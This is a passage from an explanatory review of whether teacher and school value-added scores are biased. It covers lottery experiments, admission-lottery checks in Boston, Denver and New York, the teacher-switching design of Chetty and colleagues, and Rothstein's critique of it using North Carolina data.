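The control for the class's average traits, including its average prior score, had a slope of 1.15 (standard error 0.34), which suggests that it was removing real differences between teachers. In these schools, better teachers apparently tended to get stronger classes, and the model attributed part of their effect to the students' classmates. However, the slope fell to 0.64 and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included all the components together, which weakens this evidence. Chetty and colleagues' teacher constants would guard against this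 problem, but they require several years of data per teacher, and Kane and colleagues computed their scores from only one year.

The main score had a slope close to 1 even though it probably left out some real teaching, because the missing part was unrelated to the score that remained. The score was too low for teachers with strong classes and too high for teachers with weak ones, but these errors didn't affect the average relationship. In practice, then, scores can have little forecast bias and still be wrong for individual teachers.

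### How much bias the experiments could miss

A slope consistent with 1 may also be consistent with a lot of bias. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors, except for the Los Angeles figures, which are implied by Bacher-Hicks and colleagues' combined estimate.

| Experiment | Slope | 95% confidence interval | Largest forecast bias in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, math | 0.85 | 0.51 to 1.20 | 49% |
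| Six districts, math | 1.04 | 0.77 to 1.31 | 23% |
| Six districts, English | 0.70 | 0.28 to 1.11 | 72% |
| Four districts, math | 0.85 | 0.40 to 1.29 | 60% |
| All three, math | 0.95 | 0.75 to 1.14 | 25% |

The combined math estimate is the best of these, and it is good evidence that most of what the scores measure is teaching. But if true teacher effects have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the lasting errors are unrelated to teacher quality, forecast bias of 25% would mean errors with a standard deviation of about 0.09, more than half as large as the true effects. With the combined estimate's forecast bias of about 5%, the errors would still have a standard deviation of 0.036.

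The experiments are least informative about reading, which is the subject of Rothstein's scenarios. If teachers got the same kind of class every year and the errors were unrelated to quality, forecast bias after controlling for last year's score would be about 1% in his scenario where principals know only students' past achievement. It would be about 31% in the scenario where they also have other, equally informative knowledge. The English slope of 0.70 matches the second scenario almost exactly, but its interval also includes the first.

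### The teachers who were not in the lottery

Principals decided which teachers could take part, and they could not include a teacher they thought unsuited to some of the classes. This rule excluded most teachers who specialize in students with disabilities or students learning English. These teachers' classes differ most from their colleagues'.

Kane and colleagues found that the participants' schools did not already assign classes more or less at random. Teachers at the same school had lasting differences in their students' average prior math scores. The standard deviation of these differences was 0.30 among participants, 0.44 among the other teachers at their schools, and 0.38 at schools outside the project. The experiment therefore tested the scores under substantial sorting, though less than is typical. These figures describe sorting on prior scores, which the model controls for. If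 sorting on unrecorded traits follows the same pattern, the experiment understates the bias for teachers who were left out.

The sample also shrank for more ordinary reasons. In Bacher-Hicks and colleagues' study, 316 teachers took part over three years, but only 132 were still teaching at participating schools in the last year. Of these, 78 were still interested and had an interested principal, and 66 met all the other conditions. Even among teachers who entered a lottery, the results mostly describe those whose schools followed it. A principal may override the lottery because she cares a great deal about which students go to which teacher, and her school then contributes little to the estimate.

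None of the three experiments attached rewards or penalties to the results, and Kane and colleagues warn, as Rothstein did, that bias could grow once districts use the scores for high-stakes decisions. Kane and Staiger worked on all three, so the experiments are not fully independent.

### Comparing schools with admission lotteries

Each of these lotteries took place within a school. Districts also compare teachers at different schools, whose students may differ in ways that students at the same school do not. Kane and colleagues say their evidence does not apply to such comparisons. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues knew of only one study, by Steven Glazerman and Ali Protik in 2014, that had randomly assigned teachers across schools. Its results for elementary teachers were consistent with no bias, but those for middle school teachers were too imprecise to be useful.

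Admission lotteries also let researchers study sorting between schools. When a public school has more applicants than seats, many cities use random numbers to choose among applicants with equal priority. Researchers can measure what the school adds by comparing applicants who won a seat with those who lost, then check whether the school's value-added score predicted that difference. These scores rate whole schools rather than teachers, but they adjust for prior scores in the same kind of way.

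Angrist, Hull and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Lotteries for School Value-Added*, used admission lotteries to check school scores in Boston. They computed scores for 51 schools from the records of about 28,000 sixth graders, of whom 8,718 had been in an admission lottery. Of these schools, 28 had enough lottery applicants to be useful for the check.

Their test is more demanding than the ones for teachers because it checks the prediction for each school's lottery as well as the average. For example, the scores might predict that winning a seat at either of two schools will raise a student's results by 0.10, when the true gains are 0.20 at one school and 0 at the other. The prediction is then right on average but wrong for each school, an error that a test of each lottery can detect and a test of the average slope can miss. The teacher experiments couldn't check each teacher's score individually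 because each teacher had only one randomly assigned class.

Angrist and colleagues found moderate but statistically significant bias in the Boston scores, even in models that control for students' prior scores. The scores were still useful and highly correlated with what schools actually added. In a simulation based on the Boston data, replacing the lowest-ranked school with an average one raised its students' results by 0.24 standard deviations. With perfect knowledge of which school was worst, the gain would have been 0.37.

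The lotteries can also improve the scores. A lottery estimate is unbiased but noisy, because few students are in any one lottery, whereas an ordinary score is precise but biased. The best combination gives more weight to whichever is likely to be closer to the truth. In a simplified version with independent errors, the weight on the lottery estimate is

$$w = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{score}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{score}} + \sigma^2_{\text{lottery}}}$$

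where the two variances measure the typical squared error of each estimate. If the score is typically off by 0.10 and the lottery estimate by 0.20, then $w$ is 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The combined estimate is typically off by 0.089, which is better than either alone. Schools without a lottery benefit as well, because the other schools' lotteries show how large the bias tends to be and which way it tends to run. In Boston, the full method reduced the mean squared error by 30% and raised the gain from replacing the lowest-ranked school from 0.24 to 0.32. The combined scores were still somewhat biased.

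In later work on Denver and New York City, the same economists removed nearly all of the bias by controlling for each student's chance of getting an offer from each school, along with prior scores. *Credible School Value-Added with Undersubscribed School Lotteries* (Angrist, Hull and colleagues, 2024) calculates these chances from the rules of the algorithms both cities use to assign students. Families rank the schools they want, schools give priority to certain applicants, such as siblings of current students, and a tie-breaker, often a random number, settles the rest.

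The chances are informative because they depend on where a family applied. Two children with the same test scores may have parents who differ in ambition, and the parents' list of schools partly reflects that ambition. The method still assumes that, among students with the same chances and prior scores, those who turn down an offer would have done as well as those who accept it. Angrist and colleagues used the random part of the offers to test this assumption and could not reject it. The method worked even for the effect of New York high schools on SAT scores, where the prior scores came from quite different tests.

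The researchers also developed a second method for districts with poorer data, such as those where the pandemic canceled a year of tests. Some schools have room for everyone who applies and hold no lottery, so the researchers used the random offers at other schools to estimate how effectiveness varies with a few school characteristics, then applied that relationship to every school. This reduced the errors when prior scores were old or missing, but added little in Denver and New York when the better controls were available.

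The Boston result gives reason for caution when comparing teachers across a district. If families who choose a certain school have children who learn faster than their prior scores predict, every teacher there may get some unearned credit, and assigning classes at random within the school would not reveal it. The Denver and New York results suggest that controlling for where families applied could remove much of this credit, but the researchers tested that control on school scores, not teacher scores.

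## Using staff changes to check the scores

A lottery needs principals and teachers who are willing to take part, and schools that follow the result. Chetty and colleagues used existing records to measure forecast bias without a lottery. They began with facts about students that the value-added model leaves out, then looked at how a grade's results changed when its teachers changed.

### Facts the model leaves out

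Suppose one teacher's score is 0.10 higher than a colleague's. In an ordinary year, her students' residuals will also be about 0.10 higher on average, because the score is built to be the best linear prediction of those residuals. In the data, the slope of residuals on scores was 0.998.

To separate teaching from sorting in that gap, write a student's residual as $\theta + u$, where $\theta$ is the teacher's effect and $u$ is everything else that the controls miss. The slope of 1 then splits into two parts:

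$$1 = \frac{\text{Cov}(\theta,\hat\theta)}{\text{Var}(\hat\theta)} + \frac{\text{Cov}(u,\hat\theta)}{\text{Var}(\hat\theta)} = \lambda + B$$

The part with $\theta$ is $\lambda$, the slope that random assignment would give, so the part with $u$ is forecast bias. Nobody can observe all of $u$, but a researcher with new information about the students can observe part of it.

Chetty and colleagues found such facts in federal tax records, which they matched to about 90% of the observations. The records include the parents' income, whether they were married, owned a home or saved for retirement, and the mother's age when the child was born. The researchers removed the part of these traits that the model's controls already predict. They used the remainder to predict each student's residual from parents alone, estimating the relationship only among students who had the same teacher. They then regressed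 that prediction on the teacher's score.

The slope was 0.002, which implies a forecast bias of 0.2% from parents' traits. Those traits account for 0.0002 of the 0.10 gap between the two teachers' students.

The same calculation with students' scores from two years earlier gives 2.2%. Like Rothstein, Chetty and colleagues found that classes differ in students' earlier gains, but these differences barely affect the value-added scores. In correspondence they cite, Rothstein agrees that bias from recorded traits is too small to matter and writes that "the worrying scenario is selection on unobservables".

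Both checks could have shown much more bias than they did. Forecast bias would have been 15% if the predictions based on parents had correlated perfectly with teachers' scores, and 60% if the predictions based on older test scores had. The actual correlations were 0.014 and 0.037, respectively.

But each figure equals the total forecast bias only if principals sort students on nothing else that affects their test scores. A principal might, for example, give one teacher the children who have just started to enjoy school, and neither tax records nor old test scores would show it.

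A more recent study, *The Role of Teacher Private Information in Predicting Student Test Scores* (Aucejo, Gok Karci and Ugalde Araya, 2026), found a trait of this kind in teachers' judgments of their students. Between 2007 and 2011, teachers in North Carolina recorded on exam day which of four achievement levels they thought each student had reached. Their judgments differed from the test results for about 40% of students. These differences helped predict the next year's scores, even after controlling for prior scores and many other traits. For math, they were more informative than gender, race, poverty, special education and English-learner status combined. A principal could easily hear such judgments from last year's teacher before forming the new classes.

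When Aucejo and colleagues applied Chetty and colleagues' calculation to these judgments, they found forecast bias of 1.1% in math and 3.1% in reading. These figures are still small, but they are many times larger than the one for parents' traits, and they come from a crude four-level rating. Adding the judgments to the model also moved about 10% of the math teachers and 14% of the reading teachers in the lowest tenth out of it. (The study also reports that about a third of the teachers in the lowest 5% left that group, which is hard to square with the smaller changes in the lowest tenth.)

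### What a staff change should do to a grade

Chetty and colleagues needed a check that would also detect sorting on traits nobody had recorded. Their teacher-switching design compares changes in a grade's average test scores with changes in its staff's average value-added score.

Their example is a school with three fourth-grade classes of equal size. One of the three teachers leaves and a teacher whose score is 0.3 higher takes her place. If the scores are right on average, the grade's mean result should rise by

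$$\frac{0.3}{3} = 0.1$$

If it rises by only 0.05, then half of the predicted difference between the two teachers was not real.

Averaging over the whole grade removes the effect of sorting between its classrooms. For example, three teachers may be equally good, but every year the principal gives Teacher A the children whose parents help with homework and gives Teacher C the children who get no help. After many years, A's score is 0.15, B's is 0 and C's is −0.15. Then A leaves, and a newcomer with a score of 0 takes over her class. The staff's average score falls by 0.05, so the model predicts that the grade's results will fall by 0.05 too. But the next year's grade has the same mix of children, so its average does not change. The failed prediction reveals the bias in A's score. If A's 0.15 had come from good teaching, the grade's results would have fallen as predicted.

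An ordinary score leaves out data from the year it predicts, so that a lucky class cannot raise both the score and the result. Because this design compares two years, Chetty and colleagues leave out both and compute each teacher's score from all her other years.

They then run the regression

$$\Delta \bar{Y}_{sgt} = a + \lambda\,\Delta \bar{Q}_{sgt} + \text{error}$$

where $\Delta \bar{Y}_{sgt}$ is the change in the average test score of grade $g$ at school $s$ between year $t-1$ and year $t$, and $\Delta \bar{Q}_{sgt}$ is the change in the average value-added score of its teachers, counting each teacher in proportion to her number of students. Math and English enter separately. The test scores need no adjustment for students' traits, provided that those traits do not change along with the staff.

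Staff changes are common enough to make this check practical. In a typical year, 30% of the district's teachers moved to another grade at the same school, 6% moved to another school in the district and 6% left the district. The main regression covers 59,770 combinations of school, grade, subject and year.

### Arrivals and departures

Before using every staff change, Chetty and colleagues looked at teachers whose scores were in the top or bottom 5% of those arriving in a grade or leaving it. They followed the grade's results for three years before the change and three years starting with the year of the change. They estimated the teachers' scores only from classes outside this six-year window.

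The table compares how much the staff's average score and students' average gain changed from the last year before the move to the first year after it.

| Event | Number of events | Change in staff's average score | Change in students' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring teacher arrives | 1,135 | +0.042 | +0.035 |
| High-scoring teacher leaves | 1,115 | −0.042 | −0.045 |
| Low-scoring teacher arrives | 1,148 | −0.033 | −0.021 |
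| Low-scoring teacher leaves | 1,089 | +0.034 | +0.034 |

All four changes in gains are in the predicted direction, and none differs significantly from the predicted size. The change after a low-scoring teacher arrives comes closest to differing significantly (p = 0.09).

The timing also supports the scores. When a high-scoring teacher arrived in fifth grade, for example, fifth-grade results rose at once, but the same students' fourth-grade results had been about the same as the previous cohort's. If the school had begun to attract stronger students, the fourth-grade results should have risen too.

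The evidence from departures is less clear, because results at schools that high-scoring teachers left had already been declining for several years, both in the teacher's grade and in the grade below. Good teachers may leave schools that are getting worse. The drop in the year of departure was too sharp for this trend to explain, but the trend shows that staff changes are at least somewhat related to what is happening at a school.

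### The slope, and the assumption behind it

Across all staff changes, the slope was 0.974, with a standard error of 0.033 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.91 to 1.04. Forecast bias is therefore 2.6%, with an interval that includes zero and has an upper bound of 9.1%. The three lottery experiments combined gave a wider interval for the slope in math, 0.75 to 1.14.

This precision still leaves room for errors in individual scores. If true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the errors are unrelated to quality, forecast bias of 2.6% corresponds to errors with a standard deviation of about 0.025. At the top of the interval, the errors would have a standard deviation of nearly 0.05, about a third of that of the true effects.

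The slope measures forecast bias only if changes in the staff's average score are unrelated to changes in the students, and to anything else that affects the grade's results:

$$\text{Cov}(\Delta \bar{Q}_{sgt},\ \text{error}) = 0$$

Chetty and colleagues argue that this is plausible from one year to the next. Most families would have to move to a new neighborhood to change schools, and few would do that because one teacher left. Teachers change jobs for reasons such as maternity leave, a spouse's new job or a shortage of staff in another grade. The assumption would be much weaker over ten years, when a neighborhood can grow richer and its schools can attract better teachers.

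It could also fail within a year. A new principal might hire better teachers and buy better textbooks at the same time, and the regression would then attribute the books' effect to the teachers. To prevent this, the researchers added a constant for each school in each year, so that the regression compares only grades and subjects within the same school and year. The slope was almost unchanged, at 0.957. When they also controlled for students' prior scores and for staff changes in the years before and after, it was 0.950, with a smaller standard error of 0.023. The confidence interval for this last estimate ends just below 1, so the forecast bias, about 5%, is statistically significant.

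They then tested the assumption with an outcome that new teachers can't affect. They predicted each student's score from parents' traits alone and measured how much a grade's average predicted score changed when staff changes altered its teachers' average value-added. This slope would be positive if better teachers tended to arrive along with richer families. It was 0.004, and the upper end of its confidence interval was only 0.013.

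Another check is whether staff changes in one subject affect results in the other. Middle schools usually have separate teachers for math and English, so a better math teacher should do little for English results, while a stronger group of students would probably do better in both. When the math staff's average value-added score rose by one unit and the English staff's stayed the same, English results rose by 0.038, which is not significantly different from zero. The same goes for English staff and math results. The estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could be as high as 0.20. The corresponding figure in elementary schools was 0.237, but the same person teaches both subjects there, and a teacher who is good at one tends to be good at the other.

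After these checks, Chetty and colleagues think the source of any remaining problem would have to differ between grades at the same school, change from year to year along with the staff, and be unrelated both to parents' traits and to results in the other subject. They consider such a source implausible. Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, reproduced their slope in North Carolina but found that staff changes there coincided with changes in how well prepared students were.

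Each teacher's score must come from data outside the two years being compared. For 16% of the student observations there is no such score, often because the teacher taught in the district only briefly. The main regression leaves those classrooms out, so the remaining classrooms are no longer the whole grade, and sorting between classrooms can affect the result again. If the researchers keep the classrooms and assume that the teachers are average, the slope falls to 0.877. They attribute the fall to the assumption, since an excellent teacher who stays for one year then counts as average. In grades with no missing scores, the slope was 0.990, which is reassuring, although only 17,859 of the 62,209 combinations of school, grade, subject and year had complete data.

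### Which controls matter

Researchers can repeat the design for any value-added model because it needs no new experiment. Chetty and colleagues computed the scores with several sets of controls on the same sample of students, and measured the forecast bias of each version.

| What the model controls for | Forecast bias | Standard error | Correlation with the full model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
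| Only grade and year | 65.6% | 3.7 | 0.41 |
| Everything except prior scores | 45.4% | 2.3 | 0.66 |
| Student's prior score in the same subject | 10.2% | 3.2 | 0.79 |
| Student's prior scores in both subjects | 4.8% | 3.3 | 0.87 |
| Prior scores of the student, class and school | 3.8% | 3.3 | 0.96 |
| Full model | 2.6% | 3.3 | 1.00 |

A district that used raw class averages to decide which teachers to replace would get only about a third of the improvement it expected, a forecast bias of about two-thirds. Kane and colleagues' lottery in six districts implied a similar bias, 77%, for ratings without controls.

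Controlling for students' earlier scores removes more bias than controlling for a long list of other facts about them. When the full model drops prior scores but keeps all its other controls, nearly half of the differences it predicts between teachers are not real. Prior math and English scores alone remove almost all of this bias. Controls work best when they record what principals use to form classes, or something close to it, and Chetty and colleagues suggest that large schools may form classes mainly based on last year's results and factors correlated with them.

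Adding the prior score in the other subject also reduces forecast bias, from about 10% to 5%. One likely reason is that a single test is noisy, so a second test from the same spring gives the model more information about each child.

The table doesn't show which of the last three versions is best, because their forecast biases of 4.8%, 3.8% and 2.6% don't differ significantly from zero. But the choice of version affects individual teachers' scores. Scores from the model that uses only a student's own prior scores correlate at 0.87 with those from the full model. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, only about 71% of the teachers in the top fifth under one model would be in the top fifth under the other, so a teacher could lose a bonus because of which model was chosen, even though both pass this test.

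Much of the disagreement is about whether to control for a student's classmates, and the teacher-switching design is badly suited to settling it. Classes within a school can differ a good deal in average prior score, but a whole grade's average changes little from year to year. The design averages over the grade, so it discards most of the variation that would show whether the control is right.

### Los Angeles

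Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger, in *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles*, repeated the test with records on about 590,000 students from 2004–05 to 2010–11. Their slope was 1.030, with a standard error of 0.044, so they also found no significant forecast bias. They identify the district in the original study as New York City.

Los Angeles is a useful second case because its teachers differ much more than New York's. In elementary math, the standard deviation of teachers' effects was 0.288, compared with 0.163 in New York, and the correlation between a teacher's classes one year apart was 0.66, compared with 0.43. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues suggest that principals in Los Angeles had less say in hiring and less time to judge new teachers before tenure, or that the city's tests are more sensitive to teaching. The scores were still accurate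 on average, even though students with high prior scores tended to get better teachers and this tendency was about three times as strong as in New York.

The table compares the two cities, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Version of the test | New York | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Main slope | 0.974 (0.033) | 1.030 (0.044) |
| With a constant for each school in each year | 0.957 (0.034) | 0.963 (0.048) |
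| Using only teachers who leave the school | 1.045 (0.107) | 0.972 (0.082) |
| Treating teachers without scores as average | 0.877 (0.026) | 0.993 (0.049) |
| Only grades with no missing scores | 0.990 (0.045) | 0.973 (0.048) |
| Effect on the other subject in middle school | 0.038 (0.083) | 0.282 (0.100) |

Using only departures guards against principals who keep sorting the same way after a staff change. A teacher who moves from fourth to fifth grade may have the same principal, who may again give her an easy class. A newcomer from outside usually does not know the principal or the students. In both cities, the slope based on departures is close to 1. Missing scores also matter less in Los Angeles, where the slope barely changes with how the researchers handle them.

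The check on the other subject went worse in Los Angeles. When a middle school's math staff improved, its English results also improved by a statistically significant amount. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues interpret this as a spillover, and mention that new school leadership could improve teaching in several subjects at once. They may be right, and the slope for a teacher's own subject stayed close to 1 (1.078) when they included the other subject. But Chetty and colleagues had treated the absence of such an effect in New York as strong evidence for their assumption, so its presence in Los Angeles should count against the assumption there. The difference between the two cities is only borderline statistically significant.

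Kane and Staiger also worked on all three lotteries, so the replication is not entirely independent of the lotteries. As in the lotteries, both cities' data come mainly from years when the scores had no consequences for teachers.

### Teachers who move to a different kind of school

The slope is estimated only from the staff changes that took place. If teachers of honors classes never taught regular ones, the design could not show whether their scores were too high compared with those of other teachers. Chetty and colleagues observed teachers moving from honors to regular classes, and they think the variety of staff changes in a large district makes this a minor problem.

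Staff changes are probably a weaker check on comparisons between schools, because most of the teachers who changed jobs stayed at the same school. When one teacher replaces another at the same school, any unearned credit that both get from the school's students cancels out of the predicted change. The design can therefore give a slope near 1 even if comparisons between schools are biased in the way that admission lotteries revealed in Boston.

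Bacher-Hicks and colleagues partly addressed this by splitting each teacher's score into two parts. One used only her classes at her current school, and the other was what her classes at other schools added to the prediction. The slope was 1.05 (standard error 0.05) for the first part and 0.82 (standard error 0.13) for the second. Neither slope differs significantly from 1. Results from another school are clearly informative, but they might overstate differences between teachers by a fifth or more.

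Earlier value-added scores seem to be less predictive for teachers who are paid to move than for those who move in the usual way. *Is Teacher Effectiveness Fully Portable?* examines the Talent Transfer Initiative, a program that chose low-achieving schools at random and let them offer $20,000 to high-performing teachers from higher-achieving schools. For teachers hired in the usual way, the study found a slope of 0.92, not significantly different from 1. For teachers who moved for the money, earlier scores were only moderately predictive, and their value-added fell by 0.12 standard deviations of student test scores.

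The study links this drop to a poorer match between the teachers and their new schools. If so, the old scores may have been accurate for the old schools, and the teachers were less effective in their new jobs. The same drop would occur if the old scores had credited teachers for gains that were due to their students. Either way, a district that pays its best teachers to move to its weakest schools should expect smaller gains than their scores predict, even though the same scores predict the effects of ordinary staff changes well.

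## Whether staff changes are as good as random

The teacher-switching design can measure forecast bias only if a grade's students do not change along with its teachers. Rothstein checked this in North Carolina by running Chetty and colleagues' code on about 7 million test results from grades 3 to 5. When he compared grades and subjects within the same school and year, the slope was 1.030 (standard error 0.021), compared with 0.957 in New York. Neither figure differs significantly from 1, so at first sight the scores have no forecast bias in either place.

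He then repeated the regression with the students' scores from the year before as the outcome, since the new teachers could not have affected those. If staff changes were as good as random, the slope would be zero. It was 0.144, with a standard error of 0.021. For example, when the average value-added score of a fifth grade's staff rose by 0.10, the students' fourth-grade scores were about 0.014 higher than those of the previous year's fifth graders. The association also appears outside North Carolina. In a version that compares all schools in the same year, the slope was 0.231 in North Carolina, 0.226 in New York and 0.268 in Los Angeles.

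Nobody disputes these numbers. But if better teachers tend to arrive along with better-prepared students, part of the later rise in results is due to the students' preparation, and the slope of 1.030 is too high. Rothstein adjusted for this in several ways. The main regression also leaves out classes whose teachers have no score from other years, so he added those classes back and counted their teachers as average.

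| How the regression allows for students' preparation | Slope without the unscored teachers' classes | Slope with those teachers counted as average |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.030 | 0.904 |
| Controls for the change in prior scores | 0.933 | 0.860 |
| Adjusts results for everything in the value-added model | 0.931 | 0.894 |
| Uses gains instead of scores | 0.889 | 0.832 |

The standard errors are all about 0.02 or less, so every slope except the first is significantly below 1. Rothstein's preferred estimate is about 0.85, which means forecast bias of about 15%. The estimate is near the middle of the range of 0.6 to 1 he considered plausible after his 2009 simulations.

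### What 15% would mean for rankings

Forecast bias describes an average, but a teacher cares about the error in her own score. If the lasting errors are unrelated to true quality, their variance as a share of the variance of true teacher effects is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\omega)}{\text{Var}(\theta)} = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

If bias is uncorrelated with teachers' true effects, its variance is 11% of the variance of true effects for a slope of 0.90 and 18% for a slope of 0.85. The share is larger if bias tends to raise the scores of worse teachers. Rothstein cites a 2015 estimate by Horváth that the correlation between bias and true effects is −0.3 for North Carolina teachers, which implies a share of 32% for a slope of 0.85. Rothstein concludes that the share is between 10% and 35%, a range that includes all three figures. The standard deviation of the bias would then be about 0.3 to 0.6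 times that of the true effects.

To see how this affects a ranking, suppose a district identifies the lowest-scoring 10% of its teachers. The table shows what share of them don't belong in that group, assuming normal distributions and enough classes for chance to average out. For a slope of 0.85, Rothstein reports results of over a quarter and over a third. The other figures extend his calculation.

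| Slope | Wrongly in the bottom tenth, if errors are unrelated to quality | Wrongly in the bottom tenth, if the correlation is −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.957 (New York) | 15% | 28% |
| 0.90 | 22% | 35% |
| 0.85 | 28% | 39% |

The correlation matters about as much as the slope. If it is −0.3, even with the New York slope, as many teachers end up in the wrong group as with a slope of 0.85 and no correlation. But the evidence for −0.3 is weak. Besides Horváth's estimate, Rothstein cites −0.35 for schools in Boston, with a large standard error. His own earlier comparison of models, which covered only recorded traits, gave +0.11. The switching design cannot measure the correlation, and Rothstein says that without an assumption about it, the variance of the errors could be anywhere from 4% to 100% of the variance of true effects.

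In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers: Reply to Rothstein*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) agree that the design does not settle this question. They write that teacher-level bias could be larger than Rothstein suggests even if forecast bias is smaller than their own estimate, and that researchers should measure it directly with new experiments or designs.

Real scores also contain chance errors. Rothstein considers a district that averages three years of data, each with a reliability of 0.4. With a slope of 0.85 and no correlation, nearly half of the teachers in the bottom tenth would not belong there. By the same calculation, chance alone would misplace about 42% of them, so sorting adds roughly seven percentage points.

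### Teachers without a score

Teachers who appear in only one year of the data have no score. They account for 27% of the student observations in North Carolina, 16% in New York and 8% in Los Angeles. A researcher can drop their classes or guess their scores, and either choice can bias the slope.

Suppose a grade has two equally good teachers, but the principal always gives the keener students to Teacher A. Teacher A's score is 0.10 and Teacher B's is −0.10, only because of sorting. Then A leaves, and a newcomer who stays for only one year takes over the keener students. The newcomer is as good as A, so the grade's results do not change.

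| | Predicted change | Measured change in results | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the newcomer's class | −0.10 | −0.10 | 1 |
| Count the newcomer as average | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping the newcomer's class removes the keener students from the second year's average, so results seem to fall exactly as the scores predicted. The slope is 1 even though the scores measure only sorting. This is Rothstein's main objection to the original regression. Dropping the classes is safe only if principals do not sort students between classrooms, and the regression is meant to test whether such sorting matters.

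Shrinkage also implies counting the newcomer as average, because a score based on no data shrinks all the way to zero. Rothstein adds that Chetty and colleagues were inconsistent. They counted as average those teachers who appear in both of the compared years but in no others, and in a companion article on adult outcomes they did the same for every unscored teacher.

Chetty and colleagues reply that unscored teachers shouldn't be assumed to be average, because teachers at the same school tend to resemble each other. In New York, the value-added of teachers who enter a grade has a correlation of about 0.2 with that of the teachers who leave it. Suppose the scores are perfectly accurate and a teacher with a score of −0.10 leaves. The best guess for her unscored replacement is −0.02, so results should rise by 0.08 in a grade with one class. A researcher who assumes the replacement is average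 predicts a rise of 0.10. The slope is then 0.8 even though the scores have no bias.

The size of this effect depends on how many of the arriving and departing teachers lack scores. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.2 and 20% of scores missing at random, Chetty and colleagues got a slope of about 0.93 instead of 1. The expected slope in a simulation of this kind is

$$\frac{1-\rho}{1-(1-p)\rho}$$

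where $\rho$ is the correlation and $p$ is the share of scores that are missing. This gives 0.95, and the reported 0.93 is within the simulation's sampling error. But the simulation replaces every teacher every year. In real schools most teachers stay, and the missing scores belong mainly to those who come and go. If half of these teachers lacked scores, the slope would be 0.89 in New York, which would fully explain why it fell from 0.974 to 0.877 when the researchers counted unscored teachers as average. In North Carolina, where the correlation is about 0.15, the same share would explain about two-thirds of the fall from 1.030 to 0.904. Rothstein acknowledges this downward bias but doubts that it is important. He probably underestimates it.

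Chetty and colleagues prefer not to guess missing scores, so they use only grades in which every teacher has one. The slope in these grades was close to 1 in New York and Los Angeles and 1.081 in North Carolina, with standard errors below 0.05. They argue that anyone who attributes a slope near 1 to missing teachers must explain why it stays near 1 when no teachers are missing. Rothstein calls these estimates imprecise. Chetty and colleagues answer that they are precise enough to reject the slopes he gets by counting unscored teachers as average.

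Rothstein's better objection is that these regressions compare all schools in the same year, rather than grades within a school. In North Carolina, that comparison gives a slope of 1.097 for the whole sample, significantly above 1. The slope falls to 1.030 when he compares grades within schools. The 1.081 for complete grades may be too high for the same reason. Grades with complete data also make up less than a third of the total in New York and North Carolina, and their staff and students may be unusually settled.

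Los Angeles provides a cleaner test because fewer scores are missing and 63% of grades are complete. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues filled the gaps in several ways, and the choice hardly affected the slope. It stayed near 1 when they counted unscored teachers as average, and it was 0.996 when they estimated each one's score from her experience. The unscored teachers' actual results in the two compared years averaged 0.049 below the mean, and using that figure gave a slope of 0.998.

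### The same data on both sides

The other dispute is about the prior-score test, which resembles the future-teacher test. Chetty and colleagues raise a similar objection to it, that a sound model can fail. In this case, it can fail because a teacher's score and her students' prior scores may contain the same test results.

Suppose a school has one class per grade, and all its teachers are exactly average. In 1993 Ms. Lee teaches fourth grade, and her students do 0.20 better than predicted because the test happens to cover what they reviewed that week. In 1994 she moves up to fifth grade with the same students. In 1995 she leaves, and a teacher with a score of zero replaces her.

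The design compares the fifth grades of 1994 and 1995, so the researchers leave those two years out of Ms. Lee's score and keep 1993. If shrinkage halves the result, her lucky 1993 class gives her a score of 0.10.

| | Fifth grade in 1994 | Fifth grade in 1995 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's score | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Students' fourth-grade scores | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Students' fifth-grade scores | 0 | 0 | 0 |

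The teacher's score and the students' prior scores fall together because both include the lucky 1993 test results. The school therefore fails the placebo test, even though the 1995 students are no weaker than the 1994 students. The main regression is still sound. It wrongly predicts a fall in scores at this school, but shrinkage already corrects for lucky scores on average across many schools.

The same thing can happen when nobody changes grades. A school's math lessons may match the state test unusually well one year and raise scores in every grade. This raises both the fifth-grade teacher's score and the prior scores of the fourth graders she will teach the next year. Rothstein suggested leaving a third year out of each teacher's score to prevent this overlap. Chetty and colleagues point out that a third year is not enough if the effect fades gradually. A school whose scores are 1 point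 too high in 1992 and half a point too high in 1993 would still fail the test, because the 1992 results are in the teacher's score and the 1993 results are in the students' prior scores.

They demonstrated the problem by simulating 10,000 schools with random assignment and a true slope of 1. Each school had good and bad years that affected all of its classes and partly carried over to the next year. The simulated design gave a slope of 0.997 for current scores and 0.138 for prior scores, although the latter might naively be expected to be zero. Leaving out a third year reduced the prior-score slope only to 0.097. Adding a constant for each school in each year reduced it to 0.009, because those constants absorb the good and bad years.

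The simulation shows that a valid design can fail the test by about as much as the real one did in North Carolina, but not that shared data caused the real failure. Rothstein's figure of 0.144 comes from a regression with a constant for each school in each year, which already accounts for good and bad years that affect a whole school. For shared data to explain that figure, the good and bad years would have to be specific to one subject, such as math, or teachers would have to move up with their students. Both are plausible, and researchers can check them by removing the staff changes that might be responsible.

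### Removing the shared data

Chetty and colleagues did this in New York. The last column below shows the slope they would have expected if the differences in prior scores reflected lasting differences between students. The calculation assumes that each extra point of prior score adds 0.66 points to this year's score, as it does for students in general.

| Staff changes used | Slope for prior scores | Slope for current scores | Expected slope for current scores |
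|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.171 | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Without teachers who moved up from the grade below | 0.052 | 0.923 | 0.879 |
| Without any teachers who changed grades within the school | 0.031 | 0.968 | 0.865 |
| Only teachers who changed grades within the school | 0.258 | 0.950 | 1.015 |
| Without teachers who moved up, and with a constant for each school, year and subject | −0.023 | 0.942 | 0.829 |

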